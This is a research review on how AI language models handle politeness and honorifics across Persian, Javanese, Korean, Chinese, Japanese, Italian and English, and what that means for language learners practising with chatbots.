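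*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found a more abrupt change in a larger OLMo model, where a preference for harmless options was absent before DPO and then appeared suddenly. A sister model built for reasoning went through the same stages but did not acquire this preference. The chat model was trained on rankings of replies to users, and the reasoning model on rankings of chains of reasoning, so the preference probably came from what was being ranked rather than from DPO itself. Neither study tested politeness, but a model could acquire cheerfulness in the same way.

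However, post-training shifts different models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared models before and after post-training, using cases where a person's own preference conflicts with a cultural norm. Llama moved furthest towards favouring the personal preference, and Qwen moved slightly in that direction, while DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards the norm. A student who would rather call her professor by his first name might therefore get different advice from two assistants, even if both were pretrained on similar text.

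Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, argue that RLHF has flattened cultural differences in emotional tasks into a relentlessly positive "service persona". They tested GPT-4o and the Chinese model ERNIE 4.5 in two languages on tasks from cross-cultural psychology, such as rating how often one would ideally like to feel excited or calm. The results are evidence that the models respond in a uniform manner, but the study did not test either model before RLHF, so the claim that RLHF caused this is an inference.

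### The language of the prompt

A bilingual learner can ask a chatbot the same question in either language. *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) tested whether the choice of language affects the answer, using two concepts from cultural psychology. Social orientation is how much a person prioritizes their own goals (independent) or the group's (interdependent). Cognitive style is whether a person reasons mainly from formal logic and individual traits (analytic) or from context and relationships (holistic). Psychologists associate an independent orientation and analytic style with Americans, and an interdependent orientation and holistic style with Chinese people.

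The models were GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, according to Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*. Each answered every measure 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese, with a fresh start each time. Some measures were rating scales, with statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group", an example given in MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*. Others were small tasks:

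| Task | Prompted in Chinese | Prompted in English |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a pair of circles to represent a person and their family or colleagues | More overlap | Less overlap |
| Explain why someone behaved as they did | More weight on the situation | More weight on personality |
| Judge the argument that cigarettes are healthy because they are made of plants, and all things made of plants are healthy | More likely to reject it as absurd | More likely to accept it as valid |
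| Estimate the chance that two fighting kindergarteners will become lovers as adults | Higher | Lower |
| Recommend a slogan for an insurance company | More often the family's future | More often the customer's own peace of mind |

Lu and Zhang told Dolan that the effects were medium to large by the standards of behavioural science. In an exploratory part of the study, the researchers kept the prompts in English but added "You are an average person born and living in China." The English answers became more interdependent and holistic, and closely resembled the answers to Chinese prompts. This shows only that one sentence moved the model towards its own Chinese answers, which may differ from what people in China would say.

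Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, dispute the main result, objecting that the original tasks had only 4 to 12 items each. The objection is fair, because asking the same four questions a hundred times shows little about how a model would answer others. They wrote 30 to 60 items per experiment and gave them to eight newer models, including GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5. Prompt language had no consistent effect. It affected GPT's answers in two of the four main experiments and ERNIE's in one.

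Sun and Wang's experiments differed from the original in more than size. They had to write new items because Lu and colleagues had not released theirs, and they required the models to give reasons. In the experiment on explaining behaviour, they told the models to respond as an average Chinese person in both languages. Lu and colleagues' findings suggest that this instruction would remove most of the difference between English and Chinese responses, so the experiment is a weak test of that difference. The results of the other experiments are harder to dismiss. Hu and colleagues, who also used newer models, got mixed results. The effect of language matched the known human difference in 8 of 18 comparisons, contradicted it in 7 and was absent in 3.

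Prompt language still makes some difference in recent models. *Model Audit*, which covers GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among others, found that every commercial model it tested described Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. The evidence closest to manners comes from Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, which covers 309,815 real conversations in the 20 languages people most often use with Claude. Claude showed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, where it was more inclined to use polite language, joke and affirm people's ideas. In English and Russian it was more inclined to challenge assumptions and ask for evidence. These differences remained after Anthropic adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. However, Claude itself did the labelling, and the four dimensions in the analysis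 capture only 15% of the variation in its expressed values.

Anthropic did not choose these differences and does not know how many of them are desirable. Some may reflect real conventions of Hindi and Arabic conversation. But a learner of Hindi whose practice partner praises everything can't tell whether the praise is a Hindi convention or a side effect of training.

People use English in societies with very different habits. In MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), Zhang says that people in Singapore and Malaysia who use AI in English may absorb individualistic values from its training text, which comes mostly from countries such as the United States. For example, a student in Singapore who asks in English how to turn down her aunt's invitation may get advice better suited to an American family.

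### Recognising a background without using it

One might hope that a model would notice the Singaporean details in her message and adjust. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested whether models do this, using units of measurement. Units make a convenient test because, unlike politeness, they usually have one right answer per country. (Even so, the researchers had to leave Britain out of the questions on distance and room size, because the British mix metric and imperial.)

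They built 4,992 short English conversations between a user and a chatbot, each about a picture, with versions for ten countries. The user might mention a thermometer bought at Fnac, a French chain, or give a phone number in the French format, and then ask for the temperature shown. The researchers put two tasks to the models separately: name the user's country, and answer the question. Ideally, the answer y should weigh up every background B that the conversation X makes plausible:

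P(y | X) = Σ P(y | X, B) × P(B | X)

If the conversation makes it 90% likely that the user is French and 10% likely that she is American, the first factor favours Celsius in the French case and Fahrenheit in the American one, so Celsius should be by far the more likely choice.

The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and several open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. With one cue, they named the right country about 80% of the time, and with two they were almost perfect. With no cues, they chose the right units 30% to 60% of the time, since a guess is often right, but this improved much more slowly as cues were added, even though the prompt told them to suit the answer to the user's cultural background. People who had lived in those countries chose suitable units in 91% of the conversations they checked.

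The models evidently had both pieces of knowledge but did not combine them. When instructed to work out the user's background before answering, the best models chose the right unit about as reliably as they named the country, but smaller models still lagged. Translating the conversation helped but did not solve the problem. In a small trial with Korean, French and Portuguese versions, one model easily recognised the user's background but still gave 5% of prices in US dollars, even with two cues.

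Some questions had no single right answer, such as whether a clock shows "evening" or "night". With more cues about the country, the models' answers varied more between countries, which looks like adaptation. But many of Gemini's changes were largely the same whichever country the cues pointed to. For example, adding a first cue changed one answer from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries.

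This experiment leaves out some of what makes politeness harder to adapt than units of measurement. Knowing that a user is French is enough to choose Celsius, but wording a request also depends on the distance, power and imposition in Brown and Levinson's formula. Adapting to a language learner's own background is also often a mistake. If a Japanese student is writing to a professor in Manchester, the email should suit the professor. A model could correctly infer that she is Japanese, apply Japanese norms, and give her a bad English email. Her background is useful for the explanation, because it suggests which British habits will surprise her.

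### What an app adds

An app's developer can decide much of this in advance by giving the model instructions that the learner doesn't see, often called a system prompt. For example, it might read: "You are Emma, a barista in Seattle. Be friendly, use simple words and praise the learner's effort." This sets a place, a relationship and a manner of speaking. A learner who gets on well with Emma has learned how to chat in a Seattle café, but the app may present this as English in general.

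The wording of such instructions matters a lot. Lu and colleagues changed answers across a range of tasks with one sentence about China, while in Miao and colleagues' experiment a general request to suit the user's culture often failed. The choice of model matters too. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more likely to affirm users' ideas and mirror their tone, while Opus 4.7 more often criticised their work. If an app switched from Sonnet to Opus, a learner who asked "Was that polite?" might start getting corrections instead of encouragement, even if her own language stayed the same.

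Simplifying language to the learner's level can also remove politeness. "I was wondering if I could have more time" uses a past continuous verb and an embedded question, so an app that keeps to beginners' grammar may offer "Can I have more time?" or even "I need more time." These make the same request but lose most of the softening, which is the kind of wording Nguyen's Vietnamese students had trouble with. The effect differs in Japanese, where beginners' courses usually start with the polite verb endings, so a simplified conversation may leave learners sounding stiff with their friends. These are predictions from how the languages work. An app could avoid the problem by teaching a few softened requests as fixed phrases.

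Apps can also reuse a lesson for speakers of many languages. Duolingo, a widely used app, builds a base course in, for example, Japanese, and then adapts it for speakers of different languages. In April 2025 it announced 148 new courses, more than doubling its catalogue. The company said that its first hundred courses had taken about twelve years, and that generative AI had helped it produce the new ones in about a year.

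These courses do not necessarily teach the wrong norms. A Korean and an American learning Japanese need the same verb endings, so if the base course handles them well, reusing it gives more people a good lesson. But the two learners need different explanations. Korean verbs also mark respect for the listener, so only the American has to learn that such a choice exists. Nguyen's course had students compare Vietnamese habits with English ones, which a shared base course can't do unless someone writes the comparison for each pair of languages. It is also reasonable to suspect that the base course was written with American situations in mind and that every version inherits them, but this is an inference from how the company makes the courses. Testing it would mean checking the lessons with speakers of the language they teach.

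In the interview *Duolingo CEO Luis von Ahn on AI* (Javed, 2026), von Ahn said that half of the app's users are learning English, and that only paying users can practise conversation with AI. Learners on the free version therefore depend more on the prepared lessons, where the effects of reuse, good or bad, would be greatest. Von Ahn also called staying motivated the hardest part of learning alone. A company that believes this has a commercial reason to make its conversation partners encouraging, whatever the norms of the target language, although von Ahn did not say that Duolingo does so.

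## Testing models on the politeness rules of particular languages

A model's training gives good reason to expect mistakes about politeness, but only tests can show which mistakes it makes and how often. Researchers have run such tests in several languages, and the most thorough covers Persian.

Most published tests used models much weaker than today's. The Persian test covers GPT-4o and other models of its generation, yet *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still cites the result as a clear demonstration that models default to Western directness. Even GPT-5.1, included in a Chinese test from February 2026, is about a year old. The scores below therefore probably understate current models' abilities. But the problem may persist, since Miao and colleagues found in 2026 that a newer Gemini model could identify where a user came from and still fail to use that information.

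### Persian taarof

At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver may say "Be my guest this time." A foreigner might thank him and get out, but an Iranian would recognise the offer as a ritual and insist on paying. This system of ritual politeness, called taarof, also leads people to refuse food before accepting it, play down compliments and offer others the better chair. The right response depends on who is involved. An employee should at first decline when the boss offers coffee, but a CEO whose employee has brought a traditional tea for everyone should accept it, because declining could seem disrespectful.

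In *We Politely Insist*, Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) built a test of taarof called TaarofBench. They collected 30 types of taarof from academic and cultural sources and wrote role-play scenarios around them. Each scenario has a place, two roles, some background, an opening line and the response Iranians would expect. GPT-4 wrote two variations on each scenario, bringing the total to 450, and five native speakers reviewed them all. The model being tested received everything except the expected response and had to supply the next line. Most of the scenarios call for taarof, but it would be out of place in about a third of the total.

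GPT-4 then checked whether each reply met the expectation. It was given the expected response, so it did not need prior knowledge of the etiquette. Its ratings agreed with human judgements on 94% of a sample of 50 replies, though the sample was so small that the true figure could be as low as about 84%. For comparison, 33 people each answered 30 of the scenarios. A third were native Persian speakers, a third were heritage speakers (who typically grow up with the language at home in another country), and a third were not Iranian.

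| Replies that met the expectation (%) | Taarof called for | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8 | 90.9 |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0 | 87.3 |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3 | 81.8 |
| Five models | 34–42 | 76–93 |

The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, the small Llama 3 8B, and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with further training on Persian text. They did about as well as people who had never learned the custom of taarof. Dorna scored 40.7% in situations that called for it, slightly less than Llama, so general training on Persian had not helped. Native speakers also missed the expected response nearly one time in five, which suggests that practice varies more than the reference books imply.

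All five models did best in scenarios about gifts. Sadr and colleagues point out that Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also involve refusing a gift at first, so the training data probably included more examples of this custom. The models did worst with compliments and requests, where they were polite but too direct. In one scenario, a man who can't reach the top shelf in a shop hears a woman remark that the good stuff is always up high. Llama, playing the man, immediately asked her to get the saffron down for him.

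Translating the scenarios into Persian greatly improved the results. Where the situation called for taarof, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, GPT-4o gained 33 points and Claude gained 25. Llama and Dorna gained only 11 to 13 points, and no model reached the level of native speakers. Prompt language had a far larger effect here than any consistent effect Sun and Wang found with their psychological tasks. One possible reason is that taarof consists largely of things people say, so Persian text contains many examples of it, whereas few people write down how they would pair up circles to represent their family.

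Mentioning the country made much less difference. When Sadr and colleagues removed the words "in Iran" from the English scenarios, the scores of the three larger models hardly changed, while Llama lost 11.7 points and Dorna 4.5. A beginner in Persian will probably ask for advice in English, the language in which the models did worst, and saying that she is in Tehran may not help much.

The models' responses also varied with the other speaker's gender. In 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in that respect, GPT-4o responded as taarof expects 43.6% of the time with women and 30.9% with men, and Claude showed a similar gap. Some research finds that Iranians do use more taarof with women, but the models' explanations often had nothing to do with taarof. When a woman offered to pay for dinner, GPT-4o's response was to insist on paying, as etiquette requires, but its explanation was that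 in Iran the man covers the meal. A learner who believed that explanation would not know that taarof also requires insisting when the other person is a man or when the learner is a woman.

### Why overall accuracy and politeness scores mislead

TaarofBench's overall accuracy mixes two kinds of scenario. If s is the share of scenarios that call for taarof, then

overall accuracy = s × (accuracy where taarof is called for) + (1 − s) × (accuracy elsewhere)

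A model that accepts every offer and compliment would fail nearly all the scenarios that call for taarof but pass nearly all the others. If 70% of the scenarios call for taarof, it would score about 30% without any knowledge of taarof, and a larger share of ordinary scenarios would raise its score. DeepSeek V3 benefited from the ordinary scenarios in the English version. It had the highest overall accuracy of the five models, 56.2%, although Llama and Dorna both did better in the scenarios that called for taarof.

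The paper says that 70% of the scenarios call for taarof, but that share is inconsistent with its own results. The best score by any model on the ordinary scenarios was 93%. Even if DeepSeek achieved that score, its overall accuracy could not exceed 0.7 × 36.6 + 0.3 × 93, or 53.5%. Its reported accuracy of 56.2% is possible only if no more than about 65% of the scenarios called for taarof. Percentages elsewhere in the paper fit 290 taarof scenarios out of 450, or 64%, while the results of an experiment in retraining Llama imply about 69%. The paper also gives the number of original scenarios as both 100 and 150 (150, with two variations each, would give 450). These discrepancies do not affect the main finding, because the gap between models and native speakers appears in the separate scores, but the overall figures are best ignored.

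General measures of politeness are misleading for a different reason. Sadr and colleagues ran Llama's replies through Polite Guard, an Intel program that sorts text by how polite it is. The program rated 84.5% of the replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Iranian expectations. For example, when a colleague offered to share his lunch, Llama's reply thanked him and eagerly accepted. That is polite in English, but an Iranian would refuse first, and the program does not account for this. An app that used such a program to mark learners' Persian would make the same mistake.

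*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026), a critique of cultural tests, argues that TaarofBench is too narrow to show whether a model suits a culture in general. That is true, but a language teacher needs to know how a model handles particular customs, and a broad average could hide a failure on taarof.

A more serious limitation is that TaarofBench requires only a single line from the model, while real taarof takes several turns. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) describes a guest who refuses food twice and accepts the third offer. A model that would keep refusing could still pass TaarofBench.

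Sakhaeirad and colleagues tested whether models can recognise a breach of custom. For each of 81 Persian customs and superstitions, including taarof, they wrote one statement in which somebody follows the custom and another in which somebody breaks it. They then asked seven fairly small models to answer as Iranian insiders and judge whether the behaviour was right. Gemma 3 accepted 92% of the proper behaviour but rejected only 31% of the breaches. Some models approved of both standing up when elders arrive and staying seated for comfort. A learner who broke a custom and asked such a model whether she had behaved properly would often be told that she had.

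Llama 3.1 was the exception, accepting 63% of the proper behaviour and rejecting 73% of the breaches. Dorna2, which is Llama 3.1 with further training on Persian, accepted 91% but rejected only 30%, so it averaged about 60% over the two kinds of statement, against 68% for Llama 3.1. All seven models also did better on factual questions about Persian culture than on questions that required applying a custom to a situation, by 21 points on average. Only some of the customs concern conversation, so this evidence about politeness is indirect, but it again suggests that training on more Persian text is not enough for a model to learn when to use a custom.

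### Too much caution in English

In English, models can be too indirect, the opposite of what the Persian results might suggest. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, gave people and models scenarios in which someone asks a speaker for an opinion on, say, a presentation. Each scenario shows the speaker's true opinion, from zero to three hearts, and usually whether the speaker wants to be informative, kind or both.

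In the first experiment, the models chose among eight replies such as "It was bad" and "It wasn't terrible", and Zhao and Hawkins compared these choices with people's choices in an earlier study. The correlation with people's choices was 0.75 for GPT-4o but only 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even when the overall pattern matched, a model mostly gave the same reply every time in a situation where people chose a range of replies. This happened although the researchers sampled at a temperature of 1.0 and tried giving the speaker different backgrounds. One would expect this kind of exaggeration if preference tuning makes models consistently choose what a majority prefers, though the experiment was not designed to find the cause.

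In the second experiment, 156 people and three models wrote their own replies. Another 156 people compared the replies and preferred the model's in 66% of cases. Zhao and Hawkins also used AI annotators to label the politeness strategies in each reply, then corrected the labels by hand. When the presentation was good, people used less negative politeness (hedging and other ways of not imposing), but the models still used a lot of it. A listener could take such cautious praise for veiled criticism.

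The preference for the models' replies does not show that they were more appropriate. Zhao and Hawkins suspect that the judges paid little attention to the speaker's goal and picked whatever sounded nicer. Learners may likewise find a chatbot's wording more impressive than anything a friend would say. These results also suggest that "Western directness" is an incomplete description of the problem. The models' replies were polite, with plenty of thanks and hedges, but they were too cautious when praising an English-speaking friend and accepted an Iranian's offer of lunch too quickly.

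### Insincere politeness in Chinese

Learners also have to notice when polite words are meant as an insult. In one Chinese example, a man arrives late for a barbecue and blames the traffic. His friend replies that the restaurant should feel honoured by a visit from such a busy man. Zhang, Xiang and Liu call this mock politeness in *The Mask of Civility* (2026). They asked six models to classify 100 Chinese dialogues as polite, impolite or mock polite, using four kinds of prompt. One gave only the task, and the others added an example of each category, definitions from linguistics, or both. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

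| | Task only | Examples | Definitions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 81 | 70 | 78 | 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86 | 86 | 85 | 87 |
| Qwen Max | 72 | 81 | 79 | 83 |
| Qwen Turbo | 78 | 87 | 78 | 87 |
| Doubao 1.6 | 86 | 81 | 91 | 86 |
| Kimi K2 | 82 | 78 | 85 | 88 |

These scores can't be compared with the much lower ones on taarof because the tasks are too different. Sorting a finished dialogue into one of three categories is easier than producing the right reply, and a model that guessed would get about a third right. Zhang and colleagues did not test any people, so we can't tell whether 86% is close to what a Chinese speaker would score. AI also wrote 40 of the 100 dialogues, and its sarcasm may be easier for other models to spot.

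Zhang and colleagues' table only weakly supports their conclusions that linguistic knowledge in the prompt significantly improves accuracy and that Chinese models outperform American ones. Adding definitions alone raised average accuracy by about two points, and two of the six models did worse with them. Adding both definitions and examples raised it by about five points. The only American model was GPT-5.1, which beat both Qwen models when the prompt gave only the task. With 100 dialogues, gaps of a few points could easily be due to chance. Kimi, the only model whose errors the study analysed closely, tended to mistake mock politeness for real politeness unless the prompt defined mock politeness, a detail more useful to learners than the accuracy scores.

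### Honorifics in Javanese, Korean and Japanese

In some languages, the words or verb endings themselves show respect, so a mistake is easier to detect. Javanese, with over 98 million speakers, has four main speech levels. "Going to buy sugar" is *arep tuku gula* in Ngoko, the level for friends and equals, and *badhe tumbas gendhis* in Krama, the level for strangers and people of higher status. Ngoko Alus and Krama Alus are more respectful versions of these two. Sundanese and Madurese have similar levels, and *LoraxBench* (2025), a test suite for Indonesian languages, notes that using the wrong level can sound impolite or awkward.

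Farhansyah, Darmawan and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Understand Honorific Systems in Javanese?*, collected 4,024 sentences, mostly from a dictionary of speech levels, and asked models to identify the level of each. GPT-4o got 53.5% right and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.7%. A simple program that looked up the words in a dictionary got 88%, so the words alone were usually enough to identify the level. GPT-4o recognised 91% of the Ngoko sentences but never used the label Ngoko Alus.

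The models then had to write short conversations for 160 pairs of speakers, such as a student and a teacher, with one line each. The student should use Krama Alus, while the teacher may answer in Ngoko. GPT-4o chose the right level for 43% of the first speakers and 60% of the second. The 60% probably overstates its ability because, as with taarof, a model can gain points when its default happens to be correct. The models mostly wrote in Ngoko, and they did better on the second speaker only where Ngoko was correct. All seven, including some far weaker than GPT-4o, scored between 55% and 60% on the second speaker, as one would expect if they all used Ngoko and it was often right.

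Adding guidelines on when to use each level did not reliably help. Farhansyah and colleagues attribute the models' tendency to use Ngoko to the large amount of it in existing collections of Javanese text. This is plausible, though they did not test it by changing the training text. A student who copied such a model would address her teacher in the informal Ngoko she uses with classmates.

Korean speakers show respect largely through sentence endings. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LoCar*, tested 11 models as assistants for Korean drivers, in a project with BMW. They told each model which of three speech levels to use: casual *hae*, polite *haeyo* or the more formal *hapsyo*. The models were generally polite when they had to be but often confused *haeyo* with *hapsyo*. Because the instructions named the level, the models did not have to work out what the driver would consider appropriate,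 so their difficulty was in keeping to the right forms, which is a pragmalinguistic problem.

AI judges had trouble with the same distinction, agreeing with human raters on speech level only 69% of the time. Jeong and colleagues then added a program that checks the ending of each sentence, which raised agreement to 94%. Agreement rose most, by 52 points, for GPT-5 mini's verdicts on *hapsyo*. An app that has AI mark a learner's Korean could use the same kind of check, but the check can only confirm that the endings match a level someone has already chosen.

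There is less evidence on Japanese. Braun (2026), in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, tested TinySwallow, a very small bilingual model, on 56 items about honorifics. For each item, Braun wrote two versions of a situation that differed in one social fact, along with two possible replies, and checked which reply the model gave the higher probability. The preferred reply changed with the situation in 93% of cases, which shows that the model responds to the social setting. It does not show that the model always chose correctly, because a preference can also change in the wrong direction.

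The figure for indirect refusals, such as trailing off after *chotto* ("a little..."), was only 43%. Braun attributes this to flawed test items, in which the more polite replies also differed in length, so the result is not good evidence that the model can't refuse politely.

Learners who draft in English and have software translate the result can also end up with the wrong level of politeness. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of translation between English and Japanese, explains that English verbs have no honorific forms for the software to translate. Without explicit instructions, the Japanese version is often too casual or misplaces honorifics. The learner may know she is writing to a professor, but her English sentence does not always show it.

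### Do English norms leak into Italian?

In Persian and Javanese, researchers compared models' responses with an expected answer. For Italian, the case so far rests mainly on an argument by Manna, Eradze and Cominetti in their review, *How inclusive large language models can be?*. They point out that English dominates training text and that some of the text in other languages is translated from English. Research on Spanish and Greek has found traces of English sentence structure in models' output. Manna and colleagues reason that English habits should affect politeness, indirectness and register too. Learners who mistake the output for authentic Italian would then adopt those habits.

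Each step is reasonable, but a model could borrow English word order and still refuse an invitation as an Italian would. The evidence comes from other researchers' studies, and the Italian ones tested something else:

- Barattieri di San Pietro and colleagues gave ChatGPT a clinical test of pragmatic abilities in 2023. It did almost as well as people overall, but gave too much information, repeated itself, and had trouble with humour and physical metaphors.
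- Orsini and Brunato tested indirect speech acts in 2025. Models understood conventional ones, such as "Can you pass the salt?", but did much worse when they had to infer the meaning from context.
- Calderaro and colleagues asked models in 2025 to write Italian under set linguistic constraints. Smaller models sometimes slipped into English when the task was hard.

The slips into English are the most direct sign of English influence, but they involve the choice of language, not politeness. Long-winded answers are a weak sign of English norms, since Ryan and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF makes answers longer anyway. A model trained only on Italian could also have difficulty with unconventional hints. None of these studies compared a model's Italian requests or refusals with those of Italians.

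A discourse completion task could supply that comparison. Researchers would give the same situations to Italians, to English speakers and to a model answering in Italian, then check whether the model's directness, apologies and choice between informal *tu* and formal *Lei* match what the Italians wrote. If the model differed from the Italians in the same ways the English speakers did, that would be good evidence that English norms were leaking into its Italian. If it differed in some other way, the model's own style would be a likelier explanation. The review lists how English bias appears in Italian conversations with AI among its questions for future research.

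## Practising speech acts with a chatbot

Most tests of politeness give a model one situation and score one reply. A learner who practises with a chatbot gets hundreds of replies and has to respond to them. She may copy the chatbot's wording and judge her own by how the chatbot reacts. A model that writes a good refusal in a test can therefore still be a poor partner for practising refusals.

### The language chatbots provide

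Two studies from 2024 tested early versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI has long since replaced, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. Lee and Cook (2024), in *Exploring the potential of AI for pragmatics instruction*, gave ChatGPT 144 DCTs that called for an apology, a request or a refusal, with different degrees of power, social distance and imposition. When the imposition was larger, ChatGPT wrote more and used more politeness strategies, as Brown and Levinson's formula would suggest. It also wrote more when the relationship was closer, which does not fit the formula, though length is only a rough guide to politeness. Its apologies were shorter and contained fewer strategies than its requests and refusals, and human raters gave them lower marks for appropriateness, politeness and language.

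Chen, Li and Ye (2024), in *A feasibility study for the application of AI-generated conversations in pragmatic analysis*, compared whole conversations written by ChatGPT with ones written by students at a British university, nearly all native speakers of English. ChatGPT wrote two short conversations for each of 74 situations from earlier research, such as forgetting to meet someone at the library. The students wrote 82 conversations for the same set of situations. Students then rated the conversations without knowing which ones came from ChatGPT. ChatGPT's conversations did about as well as the students' on understanding of the context, choice of strategies, politeness, directness and respect for social norms. The raters more often thought ChatGPT had the level of formality right.

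The wording was similar too. In both sets, requests most often used forms like "could you", and reasons were the most common element of refusals. But ChatGPT's refusals contained "I understand" about once per conversation on average and "I appreciate" about twice in every three conversations, while neither phrase was among those the students used most often.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that the raters could not tell ChatGPT's conversations from human ones, but their figures suggest that the raters partly could. The raters labelled the human conversations as human 81% of the time (93 of 115 judgements) and ChatGPT's only 50% of the time (125 of 252). If they could not tell the difference, the two percentages would have been about the same.

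The right level of formality also depends on who is judging. In *Generative AI, Pragmatics, and Authenticity in Second Language Learning*, Godwin-Jones (2024) mentions a team of American and Hungarian researchers who assessed AI answers to DCTs. The Hungarian found the more formal wording more appropriate than the American did. Ratings from one British campus therefore can't show that ChatGPT's formality suits English in general.

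Written conversations also leave out much of what happens in speech. Sekitani, Ogura and Sato (2025), in *Comparing ChatGPT and Authentic Discourse as L2 Academic Speaking Partners*, compared ten dialogues by ChatGPT-4o with the transcript of a real doctoral thesis defence. ChatGPT used a wider and more advanced vocabulary and more complex sentences, which made its dialogues harder to read. Its speakers took turns properly and followed questions with answers, but they did not ask each other for clarification, change the subject or talk over one another. A single defence is a weak basis for comparison, and some of the contrast probably arises because ChatGPT's dialogues were scripted, since people who write dialogue also tend to leave these things out.

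### How the conversation goes

*Developing Interactional Competence in the Era of ChatGPT* (Waring, 2026) compares 30 spoken conversations between learners and ChatGPT with 30 between learners and proficient English speakers. Waring used conversation analysis, the close study of transcripts that record every pause, overlap and false start. All 60 conversations began with the same instruction to chat as classmates meeting on a Monday after the weekend.

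The human partners varied their responses. They murmured "mm hm", repeated a word in surprise, asked a short question or came in before the learner had finished. ChatGPT nearly always replied with several full sentences, often praise, then a reason for the praise, then a question. When a learner said she had been preparing for a job interview, it replied that this sounded exciting and that such preparation can be intense but rewarding, then asked about the job. Waring describes ChatGPT as a "perpetual cheerleader" and a "perpetual expert". One learner said she had known little about Michael Jackson's childhood and had been surprised by it. ChatGPT commented on how his childhood had shaped his music but did not respond to her surprise.

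ChatGPT also often paused for a second or more before answering. Waring notes that in human conversation, a pause like that suggests that something unwelcome is coming, such as a disagreement or a refusal. ChatGPT's pauses usually came before more praise. A learner who gets used to them could miss the hesitation when a real person is about to say no, though nobody has tested this.

Waring found the most trouble in repair, which is how speakers fix problems of hearing, speaking or understanding. In one human conversation, a learner could not find the words for the goods in Japanese outlet shops, and her partner suggested "it's not new". When another learner got stuck mid-sentence for three seconds, ChatGPT said "that sounds great". ChatGPT also failed to ask for repair when it needed to. A learner said the opera she had seen was *Moby Dick*, and after a three-second silence ChatGPT began praising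 *La Bohème*. A human partner would probably have said "Sorry, what did you see?", and the learner would have had to repeat or explain. Even when one learner asked directly what "genres" meant and how to spell it, ChatGPT defined and spelled "thriller" instead.

Some of these failures may stem more from speech recognition than from conversation skills. *Voice-Based Chatbots for English Speaking Practice in Multilingual Low-Resource Indian Schools* (2026) cites a review of 57 studies of voice chatbots, which found that the speech of young and non-native speakers is harder to recognise. Better recognition would prevent some misunderstandings, but a conversation partner would still have to notice the rest and ask about them. Waring illustrates each fault with extracts but does not count how often it occurred, so her study is better evidence that these faults occur than of how common they are.

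She also found a clear advantage in the freedom ChatGPT gave learners, who told it long stories, changed the subject, proposed meeting for coffee and asked it to speak more slowly. In a classroom, the teacher usually asks the questions and the students answer. The human partners in the study gave learners the same freedom, but many people learning English abroad have no such partner.

Text conversations show some of the same problems. Kecskés and Dinh (2025) studied more than 10,000 ChatGPT responses in simulated social situations with 45 students of several nationalities, focusing on Japanese learners of English. ChatGPT cooperated well in some respects, but it had difficulty staying relevant, gave too much information and lacked human-like ways of repairing misunderstandings. The students often corrected themselves without prompting. ChatGPT boosted their confidence by predicting what they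 meant and helping to complete their phrases. However, learners don't have to make themselves clear when a chatbot guesses their meaning correctly.

Dombi, Sydorenko and Timpe-Laughlin (2024), in *Openings and closings in human-human versus human-spoken dialogue system conversations*, found that 47 university students mostly focused on the task when speaking to a dialogue system, but did more to build a relationship when speaking to a person. A later study by the same team, *Seeking common ground with a conversational chatbot* (2025), found that learners first approached a chatbot as if it were human and then changed their strategies. Learners' language may differ less. *Evaluating chatbot authenticity* cites an experiment in which their fluency, vocabulary and sentence structure were broadly similar in role-plays with a machine and with a person. Talking to a machine may therefore give learners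 full practice in grammar but less in greetings, small talk and leave-taking, which depend on the relationship.

### A partner that never takes offence

Suppose a learner asks a chatbot to play her professor and types, "I need more time. Give me until Friday." The chatbot replies that Friday is fine and that it hopes she is well. Her request is a pragmatic failure, but the friendly reply gives her good reason to think it was appropriate. A real professor might have refused, or agreed but thought less of her.

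A chatbot's patience hides the failure from learners, but it is also one of the main attractions of practising with one. In *Optimizing ESL Learners' Speech Act Performance* (Rahman, Mudhsh and colleagues, 2025), students in Pakistan who had used a chatbot for four weeks said they had become less nervous. One said that chatbots don't laugh, and another kept trying because the chatbot "did not scold me". This is a benefit because fear of embarrassment stops many people from speaking at all. But learners then have to find out about offence in some other way, such as explicit feedback. The chatbot in this study gave some feedback of this kind. When a student simply told it to give him a book, it suggested "Can you give me the book, please?"

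Human partners are not always more informative than a chatbot. An offended professor may just write a shorter reply, which a foreign student may not notice. The Taiwanese graduate students in Nguyen's review learned little from emailing their instructor. But people sometimes refuse, look hurt or stop answering, and a learner who sees this at least knows that something went wrong.

There is some evidence that models react to rudeness, though none of it comes from learners who were rude by accident. In a study by Quan and Chen, ChatGPT gave shorter and less positive answers to impolite prompts. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, collected 22,500 prompts and answers from five models in English, Hindi and Spanish. The prompts ranged from polite to insulting, and polite ones improved average answer quality by up to 11%. The best tone was courteous or direct in English,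 deferential in Hindi and assertive in Spanish.

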